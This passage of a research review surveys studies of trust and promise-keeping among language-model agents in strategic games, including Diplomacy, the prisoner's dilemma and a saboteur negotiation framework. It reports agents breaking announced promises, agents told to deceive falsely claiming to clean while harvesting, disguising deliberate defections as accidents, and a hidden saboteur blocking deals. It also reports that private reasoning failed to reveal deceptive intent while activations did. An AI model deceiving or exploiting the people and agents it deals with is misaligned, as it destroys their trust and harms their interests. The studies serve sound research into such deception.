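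Under that design, an agent that ignored its own announcements would break half its promises in the three games with two actions and five in six in the three games with six actions, for an average of 66.7 per cent. GPT-5-mini broke exactly that share. The overall rate was 56.6 per cent, so the models' announcements did influence their actions, but only a little.

This may also explain why the models so rarely mentioned that they were breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises on a scale from no mention of the announcement to strategic awareness of breaking it. For most models, most of the broken promises scored low. They conclude that models usually break promises by pursuing payoffs without reflection, rather than by deliberate deception. However, the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, and a model has little reason to discuss a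 promise it never chose to make.

The study also somewhat supports the idea that Llama agents habitually order the cheap dish. Llama 3.3, an older model in the family, ordered it in 83 to 90 per cent of the Diner's Dilemma scenarios, even though these covered every mix of announcements by the other players. Whenever the researchers had assigned it the expensive dish, it switched to the cheap one.

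### When talk helps

Other studies have found that messages between language models make them more cooperative. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small open models play four games for ten rounds each, without telling them the number of rounds. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each player sent a one-sentence message before every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated in 42.2 per cent of rounds without messages and 72.3 per cent with them.

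The researchers use "stabilizes" to mean that agents switched actions less often from one round to the next. Averaged over the four games, agents switched 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. The researchers did not measure whether agents did what their messages promised, so an agent that promised to cooperate and defected every time would count as perfectly stable.

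The games without messages were also a strange baseline, because 92 per cent of Qwen agents and 83 per cent of Granite agents changed their action every round. They often did so even in Harmony, a game where cooperating is best whatever the partner does. Messages largely ended this switching, which accounts for much of the gain in cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose by 47 percentage points for Qwen and 27 for Granite, but by only 9 to 11 points for Falcon and Gemma, which had alternated less.

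Some of the effect may not depend on the messages' content. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the text shown before each choice. The partner's real message lowered Qwen's expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points, while a few unrelated facts, such as the colour of the sky, lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon, the unrelated facts had about the same effect as the message.

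In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) measured whether agents running on one model, Gemma 3 12B, kept their promises. Each agent had one of three roles. Neutral agents received no special instruction. Benevolent agents were told to care about their partner's payoff as much as their own. Deceptive agents were told to put their own payoff first, and could mislead the other player if this served them. In a 30-round prisoner's dilemma, neutral agents broke 1.1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84 per cent.

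Messages helped honest agents there, partly by letting them resume cooperation after an accidental defection. Deceptive agents did badly because their partners stopped cooperating with them. In a simulation where more successful roles spread through the population, the deceptive agents died out once agents could talk.

The same deceptive role did very well in a second game, in which four agents share a supply of apples and each agent either harvests or cleans up pollution in each round. Cleaning keeps the apples growing but earns the agent nothing. When messages were allowed, the earnings of a lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones rose from 3.76 to 7.13 per round, while the others' average fell from 2.14 to 1.38. In 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent told the group that it was cleaning. The others kept cleaning and had no way to stop it from harvesting.

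### Game, repetition and prompt

That contrast explains part of the difference between the studies. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, an agent can punish a broken promise by defecting against the player that broke it. In the Diner's Dilemma, Public Goods and the apple game, it can retaliate only by making things worse for everyone, including honest players. Talk in those games is therefore less likely to bring lasting cooperation, and it can make free-riders richer. Diplomacy is closer to the prisoner's dilemma in this respect, because players can choose whom to attack and whom to support.

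The studies also differed in what they told agents about future rounds. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told theirs that each round of the prisoner's dilemma had a 70 per cent chance of leading to another. In their version, an agent that defects on a cooperative partner gains 2 points immediately. If the partner then stops cooperating for good, the agent loses 2 points in every later round, or an average of 2 × 0.7/0.3 ≈ 4.7 in total, so even a selfish agent does better by keeping its word. Shi and colleagues used a single round, so breaking a promise could not lose an agent points later. The agents in *When Agents Lie* were not told at the start that there would be another round.

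However, repetition alone was not enough to make agents keep their promises. GPT-5.2 broke 92 per cent of its commitments in the tenth round of the Diner's Dilemma, after nine rounds in which every player had seen the others break theirs.

The strongest evidence concerns the prompt. Gemma broke 1 per cent of its promises without a couple of sentences permitting deception and 84 per cent with them, with the model and the game unchanged. Sajja and colleagues saw a similar effect in the other direction when they told models not to be the first to break a catering contract.

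The prompts in *When Agents Lie* contain no instruction to deceive, but they may suggest it. In the planning prompt, agents must state what they will do and, separately, what they will say in public. They must then give their "ACTUAL" action in response to a final prompt that emphasizes that the choice is private. Tirapongprasert and colleagues instead had agents choose an action before writing a message, and let them decide what to say about it. An agent that describes a decision it has already made has fewer chances to contradict itself.

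These comparisons can't show how much each difference matters, because the studies also used different models. The two that found benefits from talk used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, while the high rates of promise breaking in repeated games came from much larger ones. To separate the effects, researchers would need to run the same models through the same game and change only the prompt or whether the agents expect more rounds.

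### What a written plan reveals

*When Agents Lie* bases its premeditation rates on what agents wrote in their private plans. It calls this self-reported premeditation because a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the model's action.

The experiment also makes plans and actions likely to match. An agent has to write a plan, and the program shows it that plan again before the announcement and before the final choice. The plan could therefore lead the model to an action it would not otherwise have chosen. Requiring a written plan also helps to reconcile the high premeditation rates with the low awareness that Shi and colleagues found. A model has to spell out any difference between what it will do and what it will say if it must write down both, but not if it is asked for an action and a brief reason.

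Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked at rounds in which deceptive agents had promised to cooperate, and tried to predict whether each agent intended to do so. Predictions from the agent's private reasoning were no better than chance, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Predictions from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, scored 1.00.

This doesn't establish that the activations contain a hidden plan to deceive. The researchers recorded them as the model was stating its action, so the activations may only show which word was coming next. The agent intended to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 rounds, also a small number for such a test. Activations recorded before the agent had settled on an action would be better evidence of a plan.

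Researchers could test more directly whether an agent's written plan leads it to break its promise by deleting the plan before the agent's final choice, or replacing it with an honest one. If the agent still broke its promises just as often, the plan was probably not the cause.

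## How does trust between language-model agents form, break and recover?

Language-model agents can come to trust a reliable teammate within a few games, meaning they stop paying to check its work. If the teammate then fails, they check more again, and their trust returns more slowly than it first formed. The best evidence for this comes from a cooperative game in which the failures are errors rather than deliberate betrayals. Recent models differ widely in whether they cooperate again after a deliberate betrayal, and a model's statements about its trust are a poor predictor of its behavior.

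### What a check costs

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen used the password game mentioned in the first section, where an agent shows trust by not checking a teammate. Each of four agents starts with four coins and knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles. For the other three puzzles, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins, and the others score nothing.

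Suppose an agent with four coins is unsure only of the fourth answer, which it thinks is right with probability p. If it volunteers at once, it expects 4p coins. If it checks first, it will have three coins and a password it knows is right for the next round. But if nobody else volunteers in the meantime, it has a one in four chance of dying before it can use the password, so it expects 3/4 × 3 = 2.25 coins. Volunteering at once is then better if p is above about 56 per cent.

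Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that fixed in advance which games it would get wrong. The others could only infer D's mistakes, either when a teammate checked D's puzzle and got a different answer or when a volunteer died.

### Separating trust from caution and thrift

Some models check a lot regardless of their teammates, so a raw count of checks would measure caution as well as trust. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless copy, which reasoned normally within a game but had no information about earlier ones. The agents with memory carried a running summary from game to game, so if they checked less than the memoryless copy, something in that summary had to be the reason.

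Four of the six models checked more when D had failed in the first game than when it had never failed. Agents that had simply learned to save coins would have checked less whatever D had done, so that can't explain the drop in checking. Better arithmetic can't explain it either, because the puzzles were equally easy in every condition and an agent could see D's puzzle only by paying.

These controls don't show whom the agents trusted. Chen's main measure counts checks of every teammate, not just D. Without memory, only about 7 per cent of GPT-5.1's checks were of D, so nearly all of its later drop came from checking the other teammates less. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 3.5 checks per game, about 1.0 of which were checks of D. The measure therefore mostly shows trust in the team, or in a routine that has worked before. One Opus agent justified its choice by citing "a perfectly reliable coordination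 pattern". Games also end sooner when somebody volunteers early, which leaves the others less time to check.

### How much trust forms

Chen ran at least 50 games per model without memory, five series of games in which D was always right, and ten series of 11 games for each pattern of failures. The table gives the average number of checks per game, leaving out games in which D was wrong:

| Model | No memory | D always right | Change | D wrong in game 1 only |
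|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | −73% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | −58% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −85% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | −76% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | −41% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | −8% | 5.2 |

The four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini made fewer checks to begin with, and the paper's main text and appendix differ on whether its drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost six times a game, even with a teammate that had never been wrong.

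### What a failure does

When D failed in the first game, it had not yet built a record of reliability, but the failure still made Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro check more over the next ten games, in which D was reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as its copy without memory. Chen describes the increase in checking as general, but Sonnet averaged 2.2 checks per game whether or not D had failed.

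The models also differed in whom they checked. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48 per cent of its checks at D, up from 7 per cent without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 28 per cent, up from 3. Opus and Sonnet stayed at about 25 per cent, the share expected if they spread their checks evenly over the four puzzles. Opus checked D about as often as GPT-5.1 did, roughly once every two games. Its share was lower because it also made about 1.6 checks per game on teammates that hadn't failed, compared with 0.6 for GPT-5.1.

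A failure can also break trust that has already formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game, compared with 1.3 when D never failed. Sonnet averaged 2.9, compared with 2.2.

### Two failures together or apart

Checking declined again as D went on giving right answers, but for most models it hadn't returned to its low level by the eleventh game. How long the suspicion lasted depended on when the failures happened as well as on how many there were. For the two Claude models, the percentage of checks aimed at D was:

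| Games D got wrong | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 and 2 | 53 | 57 |
| 1 and 5 | 37 | 24 |
| 4 and 5 | 27 | 39 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 59 | 45 |

Two failures in a row at the start drew far more suspicion than two spread over five games. The number of failures can't explain this, because from the sixth game on both records contained two, and the spread-out record contained the more recent one. The models made nearly the same total number of checks in both cases, so the timing affected whom they checked rather than how much they checked.

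Chen suggests that two failures in a row lead an agent to write something like "D is unreliable" in its running summary, while two isolated failures form a less clear pattern. If so, the result may depend on the agent keeping a summary, and an agent with a complete log of past games might behave differently.

Failing early may also matter as much as failing twice in a row. Opus aimed only 27 per cent of its checks at D after failures in games 4 and 5, less than after failures in games 1 and 5, perhaps because three good games at the start had protected D's reputation. GPT-5.1 didn't show this effect. In the last three games, it aimed 92 per cent of its checks at D if the failures had come in games 4 and 5, and 82 per cent if they had come in games 1 and 2. These differences between models are tentative because there were only ten series per pattern.

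### The price of never trusting

Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly because it checked so much. When D sometimes failed, Gemini's agents survived 44 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1's. Nearly all of the Gemini agents' deaths (99 per cent) came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. Even when D was always right, Gemini's agents kept an average of 0.9 coins per game, while GPT-5.1's kept 3.8.

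Agents did well by checking little, whether or not they had learned to trust. With a reliable D, GPT-5.4-mini's agents kept 3.4 coins, about as many as Opus's and more than Sonnet's 3.1. GPT-5.4-mini had formed much less trust than either model, but it had never checked much. Agents that scored well with a reliable D didn't always score well when D failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 3.8 coins with a reliable D to 1.9 when D failed in the first two games, while Sonnet fell only from 3.1 to 2.7. The rules penalise delay heavily, so a game without that penalty could favour more careful agents.

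### Saying and doing

Asking agents whom they trust is simpler than building a game to measure it. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) examined whether agents' answers match what they do. They paired two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3), one as the trustor and the other as the trustee.

The researchers tried 24 ways of building the trustor's trust, counting variations in wording. In some, the two copies chatted for three turns, or the trustor received a friendly chat that the researchers had written. In others, the trustor's instructions described an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration, with or without a chat. None gave the trustor real evidence that the trustee was reliable.

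The explicit measure was an 18-item questionnaire that psychologists developed for people in close relationships. It covers dependability, predictability and faith, such as feeling sure that your partner will never let you down. The researchers also used investment games like the trust game, with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. To measure persuasion, they had the trustee argue against the trustor's answer to a question, such as whether the Moon has an atmosphere, and recorded whether the trustor changed its answer. The trustee used the same argument whichever method had come before.

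The measures often moved in different directions. When the researchers told the trustee to use humour in the chat, the trustor's stated faith rose by an average of 12 percentage points across the three models. The trustor's success in resisting persuasion on the yes-or-no questions fell by 16 points, which would suggest more trust. But the share of its $1,000 budget that it invested fell by 10 points.

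Buyl and colleagues then ranked the 24 methods by how much they raised each score. The rankings for two sets of persuasion questions agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.88. But of the 21 correlations between different types of measure, 20 were negative and the other was only 0.13. The strongest was −0.54, between stated faith and investments from the $1,000 budget. With 24 methods, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 could easily be chance, and only two of the 21 were stronger than that. The study therefore gives no sign that stated trust predicts investment or persuasion, and only weak evidence that it predicts the opposite. It also compares methods rather than individual agents, so it doesn't show that an agent that reports more trust invests less.

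Buyl and colleagues suggest that models report trust because of social cues and sycophancy, the tendency to tell others what they want to hear. This is plausible because the trustee itself asked the questions, often right after a pleasant chat. An investment decision depends instead on whether the trustee is likely to return the money, which small talk doesn't help to predict. DeepSeek even invested less at higher stakes after some of the chats.

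Stated trust can also change a lot as agents play together. In *When Agents Lie*, Claude agents' average trust rating of one another in the Public Goods game rose from 1.00 to 4.19 out of 5 over ten rounds.

### After a betrayal

Chen's D gained nothing by being wrong, unlike a player that defects on a cooperative partner in the prisoner's dilemma. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 was extremely unforgiving in this game. When it played ten rounds against a program that defected only in the first, GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection.

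This may have been self-interest rather than a grudge. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 exactly what the program would do, it defected in every round, which is the best strategy against a partner that never retaliates. But when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again in the third round. Defecting would still have earned more points, which suggests that GPT-4 either allowed for the other player's defection being a mistake or took the statement as a hint to be lenient.

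Newer models also rarely cooperate immediately after a partner defects. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 did so 4.5 per cent of the time, and the Gemini 3 models less than 3 per cent. Such low rates could come from permanent retaliation or from tit-for-tat, which never cooperates right after a defection but forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again. The rates also include games against programs that always defect, which an agent has no reason to forgive. After a partner had cooperated, Opus cooperated 93 per cent of the time, which looks more like tit-for-tat than like GPT-4's permanent retaliation. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, whether its partner had just cooperated or defected.

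Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, looked directly at the next move after a betrayal. They told two copies of a model that one had just defected while the other cooperated. Each could send an apology, and then both chose their next move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also offer compensation by taking over some of the other's penalty points. The table shows how often the agents cooperated after the defector apologised, in per cent:

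| Model | Defector, no compensation available | Victim, no compensation available | Victim, after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 76 | 43 (of 14) |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 66 | 100 (of 29) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 46 | 100 (of 8) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48 | 21 | 3 (of 30) |

An apology was a good predictor of the defector's next move for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not for Mistral. Victims often didn't return to cooperation even when the defector did.

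The models chose whether to compensate, so in general the results can't show what effect compensation had. The evidence for an effect is strongest for GPT-5.5, which offered compensation in 29 of 30 cases, so the rise from 66 to 100 per cent can't be due to its choosing only the easy cases. However, most of the cases without compensation also included information about an earlier round, which may account for some of the difference.

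Some of the renewed defections may have been mistakes. One Claude agent proposed that both players cooperate by choosing Option A, which was the option to defect.

Messages can help agents recover from accidents. Tirapongprasert and colleagues reversed a random tenth of their agents' moves in the prisoner's dilemma. After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 9 per cent of the time without messages and 22 per cent with them. But agents instructed to deceive used the messages to pass off deliberate defections as accidents.

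Recovery also depends on how much of the past an agent can see. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models in four games of up to 500 rounds, varying how many past rounds they could see. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it saw the last two rounds, but 21 per cent when it saw the last 80. Cooperation largely returned when the researchers replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, so the content of the history mattered, not just its length. Old defections that stay in view can apparently keep provoking retaliation long after they happened.

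### From teammates to rivals

Chen's results don't show how much an agent would trust a rival. A teammate's errors depend little on what it could gain, so ten right answers are good evidence about the eleventh. But a rival such as Germany in Diplomacy might keep ten promises because it would gain nothing by breaking them, then break the eleventh when Austria leaves Bohemia undefended. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. Such a partner could easily exploit an agent that dropped most of its defences after a few good turns, as the capable models did with D. Whether these models would drop their defences as readily in Diplomacy is unknown.

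The effect of timing may even reverse. Two broken promises in one year could both be part of a single attack, after which Germany might again have good reason to cooperate. Two betrayals several years apart could be a worse sign, because they suggest that Germany breaks its word whenever it benefits from doing so. Opus's habit of checking the whole team also needs a new test. If Germany betrays Austria, Austria may be wise to guard against Italy too, since Italy could exploit the attack, but doing so could drive away Austria's best remaining ally.

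The gap between stated trust and conduct is more likely to carry over, because rivals have an additional reason to misstate their trust. Chen's method could also carry over to Diplomacy, where an agent protects itself by keeping units at home that it could have used elsewhere. Researchers could count the units that Austria keeps near the German border, then compare that number with the count for a copy of the model that sees the same position but not the history. The measure would differ slightly, because these units can deter Germany from attacking, whereas D followed its script however often the others checked it.

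The same setup could test whether an agent distinguishes errors from betrayals. In one version, a scripted Germany would fail to support the attack on Warsaw because its order named the wrong province. In another, it would use the same army to take Bohemia. If Austria guarded its border equally long after both, it would be treating the mistaken order like a betrayal, and any trust score it carried into later negotiations would reflect that confusion.

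## Can an agent tell whom to trust, and does knowing help it?

Language-model agents can usually identify a hidden saboteur after a few negotiations with the same group, but knowing who it is doesn't by itself bring them more agreements. In the main experiment on this question, agreements rose significantly only when the agents' instructions explained how to use their trust estimates, and one model gained much more than the other. In Diplomacy, programs can spot some lies and predict fairly well which agreements players will keep. Researchers have mostly not tested whether that information would help an agent play better.

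### DipBlue's trust ratio

DipBlue, the restricted-press agent from 2015, keeps a finer record of other players than the all-or-nothing Sanctioning Agents of Kramár and colleagues. Its trust ratio for each player moves up and down with that player's behavior and drops most when an ally attacks. Ferreira and colleagues chose this because alliances in Diplomacy can end suddenly.

DipBlue gives every possible order a value, which the trust ratio then adjusts. Suppose DipBlue is playing Austria, and the best order for one of its armies is worth 10. Germany, an ally, asks for a different order worth 8. DipBlue refuses if its trust ratio for Germany is 1, but agrees if the ratio is 1.5, because the request then counts as 12. The ratio also lowers the value of attacking trusted players and raises the value of attacking distrusted ones. DipBlue applies the ratio even to agreements it has already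 made, so it may break a promise to help Germany if its trust in Germany falls.

Ferreira and colleagues played 70 games in each of several settings and recorded the average finishing position, from 1 (best) to 7. Against six copies of DumbBot, a simple program that can't negotiate, a version of DipBlue without negotiation or trust averaged 4.3. The full version did slightly worse, averaging 4.63. The researchers suggest that distrust made the full version more aggressive towards its neighbours, since their bots generally did better when their enemies were far away. But finishing positions among seven equally good players have a standard deviation of 2, so a difference of 0.33 between two averages of 70 games could easily be chance.

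DipBlue did better when it had someone to negotiate with. It did best alongside Naive, a version that negotiates but can't tell when a partner has broken an agreement. DipBlue could betray Naive without consequences, and Naive finished lower than the version that never negotiated. Two DipBlues playing together could each notice the other's betrayals, and both did better than the version that never negotiated but worse than a DipBlue paired with Naive. In a longer account of the project, Ferreira and colleagues report that negotiation helped bots whose allies were all trustworthy, that betrayal drastically reduced performance, and that tracking trust limited the loss.

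Another difference between the bots confounds the evidence for that last claim. DipBlue can both detect and commit betrayals, while Naive does neither. A DipBlue facing another DipBlue may have done better than Naive because it protected itself or because it struck back. The luck of which country a bot played also mattered a great deal. Across all the games, the bots won 44.5 per cent of the time with the strongest country and 0.36 per cent with the weakest, compared with a range of about 7 to 16 per cent in human tournaments.

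### Counting good and bad evidence

A trust ratio of 1.5 is higher than 1, but it isn't the probability of anything. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online commerce that is easier to interpret. If g is the amount of good evidence about a player and b the amount of bad evidence, then

trust = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

With no evidence, the trust score is one half. The added numbers work like one good and one bad observation made in advance, so a single encounter can't push the score to 0 or 1. The system multiplies g and b by a discount, such as 0.9, before adding new evidence, so older evidence counts for less.

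Suppose three-quarters of the evidence about Germany is good in each of two games, so each game adds 0.75 to g and 0.25 to b. Trust starts at 0.50 and rises to 1.75/3 = 0.58 after the first game. After the second, g is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.425 and b is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.475, so trust is 2.425/3.9 = 0.62. If this pattern continued, trust in Germany would level off at 0.71. Trust in a player with a perfect record could never exceed 11/12 (about 0.92).

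The beta system treats an old ally's betrayal in the opposite way to DipBlue. If Germany behaves badly after one good game, its score falls from 0.67 to 0.49, but after ten good games it falls only from 0.88 to 0.77. The smaller drop is sensible if the bad game was probably a mistake, but dangerous if it means that the alliance is over. The formula also leaves out what a player could gain by cheating, so the Learned Deviator, which kept every contract until breaking one was worthwhile, would have had its highest score just before its first betrayal.

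### Five parties and a saboteur

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can form such estimates and use them. In its framework, TASMAN, the same five agents negotiate 20 times, each time over a different project. In one game, a delivery company, a city transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board must agree on terms for a network of neighbourhood freight hubs. They negotiate five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible packages. A package is worth up to 100 points to each party, based on that party's private scores, and each party has a fixed value for no deal.

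The parties take turns proposing a package, and the other four vote on it. A package passes if at least three of the four accept it. The talks fail if nothing has passed after 15 rounds.

One party is secretly a saboteur. Its no-deal value is above 100, so it prefers no deal to any package. It has a plausible public identity, and it is told that it can vote with the majority whenever its own vote won't change the result. The four honest parties can always reach a deal without it. In the main setting, their no-deal values were between 60 and 70, and each game had eight to ten packages that all four preferred to no deal.

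Two of the honest parties in that setting are hard bargainers. Their instructions are to reject a merely acceptable package unless they have strong evidence that the others won't offer more. The other two are pragmatic and will settle for a reasonable package. A second setting has one hard bargainer and three pragmatic parties, with different scores.

Agents can't pay to check a claim, as they could in Chen's password game, and they don't see transcripts of earlier games. All they carry over is a trust estimate between 0 and 1 for each of the others, which starts at 0.5. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating it after a game:

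- With the beta reputation system, the model counts good and bad acts and ordinary code calculates the score. A party acts badly if, for example, it demands an option and then rejects it in favour of another once someone offers it. Being firm or voting no doesn't count against it.
- With a rubric, the model works out five measures, such as how often a party cast a deciding rejection and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. It then chooses how much weight to give each.
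- With free-form scoring, the model uses whatever criteria it likes.

Under the rubric and free-form methods, the new estimate is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the score for the latest game. If a party's estimate is 0.5 and it scores 0.2, the estimate drops to 0.41.

Some agents received only the scores and a short definition of them. Others also received guidance that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties is probably close to the best they can get, and that a proposer should satisfy everyone other than a distrusted party, whose vote may already be lost.

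Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both in reasoning mode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, also in reasoning mode, reached agreement in about 95 per cent of games without trust estimates, so they had little room to improve. The failures described below are therefore not typical of every model.

### Spotting the saboteur

By the fifth game in the main setting, the honest agents ranked the saboteur lowest of the four other agents in 82.5 to 100 per cent of their assessments. An agent guessing at random would do so 25 per cent of the time.

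The best method depended on the model. Over the whole series, Gemini ranked the saboteur lowest about 98 per cent of the time with free-form scoring but only about 75 per cent with the rubric. Grok did so about 96 per cent of the time with the rubric and 75 to 89 per cent with free-form scoring. The beta system was never the best for either model, but with both it ranked the saboteur lowest 89 to 96 per cent of the time.

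The saboteur's trust score often looked harmless on its own. Under the beta system, it stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to where it started, while honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. The agents recorded many good acts by honest parties but few bad ones by the saboteur, so the saboteur stood out mainly because it failed to earn trust, and an agent that looked only for very low scores would have missed it.

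Grok seems to have struggled with free-form scoring because of how it interpreted trust. When the two models chose their own criteria, they gave about three-quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and at most 3.3 per cent to obstruction. A saboteur that always says no is perfectly consistent, and without guidance Grok's average trust in it rose to 0.62. With guidance, Grok's pragmatic agents gave the saboteur 0.31 on average, but its hard bargainers gave it 0.56. Hard bargainers often described steady rejection as a sign of reliability, while pragmatic agents called it inflexible. The same parties held each role throughout, so other differences between the parties may have contributed to this gap.

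Some saboteurs were also harder to detect than others. With free-form scoring and guidance, agents detected a Gemini saboteur in 97 to 99 per cent of assessments and a Grok saboteur in 89 to 96 per cent.

### From trust to agreement

To find out whether the estimates helped, Sarker and colleagues compared agents that used them with agents that had none. They also ran two controls in which agents received the guidance but uninformative scores. In one, every score stayed at 0.5. In the other, the software drew new random scores before each game. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in agreement, out of 200 for each figure:

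| Trust estimates | Gemini, main setting | Grok, main setting | Gemini, second setting | Grok, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 45.5 |
| All 0.5, with guidance | 41.5 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 49.0 |
| Random, with guidance | 46.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 | 55.5 |
| Beta system, scores only | 53.0 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 35.5 |
| Beta system, with guidance | 50.5 | 50.5 | 46.0 | 68.5 |
| Rubric, scores only | 48.5 | 41.0 | 43.0 | 37.0 |
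| Rubric, with guidance | 45.0 | 52.0 | 42.5 | 58.0 |
| Free-form, scores only | 47.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 45.0 |
| Free-form, with guidance | 47.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 68.5 |

Scores alone never raised agreement significantly. With guidance, Grok reached agreement 9 to 23 percentage points more often than without trust estimates, under every method and in both settings. Gemini formed the most accurate estimates, using free-form scoring, but guidance made no significant difference to its results. Its largest gain over having no estimates was 16 points, in the second setting, where scores alone had already produced a gain of 12.

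The guidance worked better with real estimates than with uninformative ones. Guided agents with real estimates did better than controls whose scores were all 0.5 in every comparison, and better than controls with random scores in 11 of 12. Grok's largest gain, in the second setting, may not have come entirely from knowing whom to trust. Guided agents with random scores reached agreement 10 points more often than agents with no estimates, though that difference could be chance. Real free-form estimates added another 13 points.

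### The trust–agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues call the agreements lost through poor use of trust estimates the trust–agreement gap. For a given model and set of estimates, it is

gap = highest agreement rate possible with those estimates − actual agreement rate,

where "highest possible" means the best result that any instruction about using trust could produce. Nobody can try every instruction. But if one instruction raises agreement by 20 points while the model and the estimates stay the same, the gap must be at least 20 points.

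Comparing guided with unguided agents doesn't quite measure this, because guided agents play differently and so form different estimates. The researchers therefore ran a replay condition with Grok, in which guided agents received the estimates that unguided agents had formed. The results in the second setting, in per cent, were:

| Method | Scores only | Same scores, with guidance | Smallest possible gap | Guided agents' own scores |
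|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta system | 35.5 | 66.0 | 30.5 | 68.5 |
| Rubric | 37.0 | 65.0 | 28.0 | 58.0 |
| Free-form | 45.0 | 61.5 | 16.5 | 68.5 |

Under the beta system, the unguided agents failed to agree in 64.5 per cent of games. Better use of the same scores would have prevented at least 47 per cent of those failures. In the main setting, the replay raised the agreement rate by only 3.5 to 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

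Letting guided agents form their own estimates made no clear further difference, so the gain came from how they used the scores. This is consistent with another test, in which guided Grok agents detected the saboteur 14 percentage points more often when they began with a trust of 0.1 in everyone instead of 0.9, but did not reach agreement more often (51.5 per cent compared with 53.5).

However, part of the measured gap may have little to do with trust. In the second setting, guided Grok agents whose scores were all 0.5 agreed in 49 per cent of games, more than any group of Grok agents with accurate scores and no guidance. The guidance includes advice that is useful whatever the scores are, such as counting votes and not waiting for a party that keeps blocking. By that comparison, 13.5 of the 30.5 points for the beta system would come from general advice and the other 17 from the information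 in the scores.

### Why acceptable deals failed

In most failed games, an honest party proposed a package that would have suited all four honest parties, but one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected it. In the main setting, this happened in around 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games when it had trust estimates, and in up to 48 per cent of Grok's.

The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but hadn't worked out how the saboteur's vote affected the importance of its own. A package can survive one rejection but fails with two. If the saboteur is certain to reject it, every honest party therefore has a veto, and a hard bargainer that votes no to get better terms will block the deal. The agents recognised this in only 0.8 per cent of cases. Some concluded instead that their votes made no difference. One agent reasoned that the distrusted party would reject the package, "leading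 to the deal's failure regardless of my vote".

Other agents held out knowingly. One trusted the proposer highly but rejected a package worth 77 points because it hoped for one worth 92. If its no-deal value was 65, rejecting the 77 raised its expected score only if it had a better than 44 per cent chance of getting the 92, since (77 − 65)/(92 − 65) = 0.44. More than half of games failed, so counting on that chance was optimistic. But these agents were also following the instructions given to hard bargainers, so the results partly reflect that role.

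The models differed most in whether they connected the trust scores to their votes. Gemini ignored or set aside its trust estimates in 74 to 94 per cent of the rejections that blocked a nearly agreed deal, while Grok did so in 10 to 16 per cent. With the replayed scores and guidance, Grok's hard bargainers accepted more offers from honest parties. In 62 per cent of the cases where they settled, they argued that the saboteur would keep blocking, up from 35 per cent without guidance.

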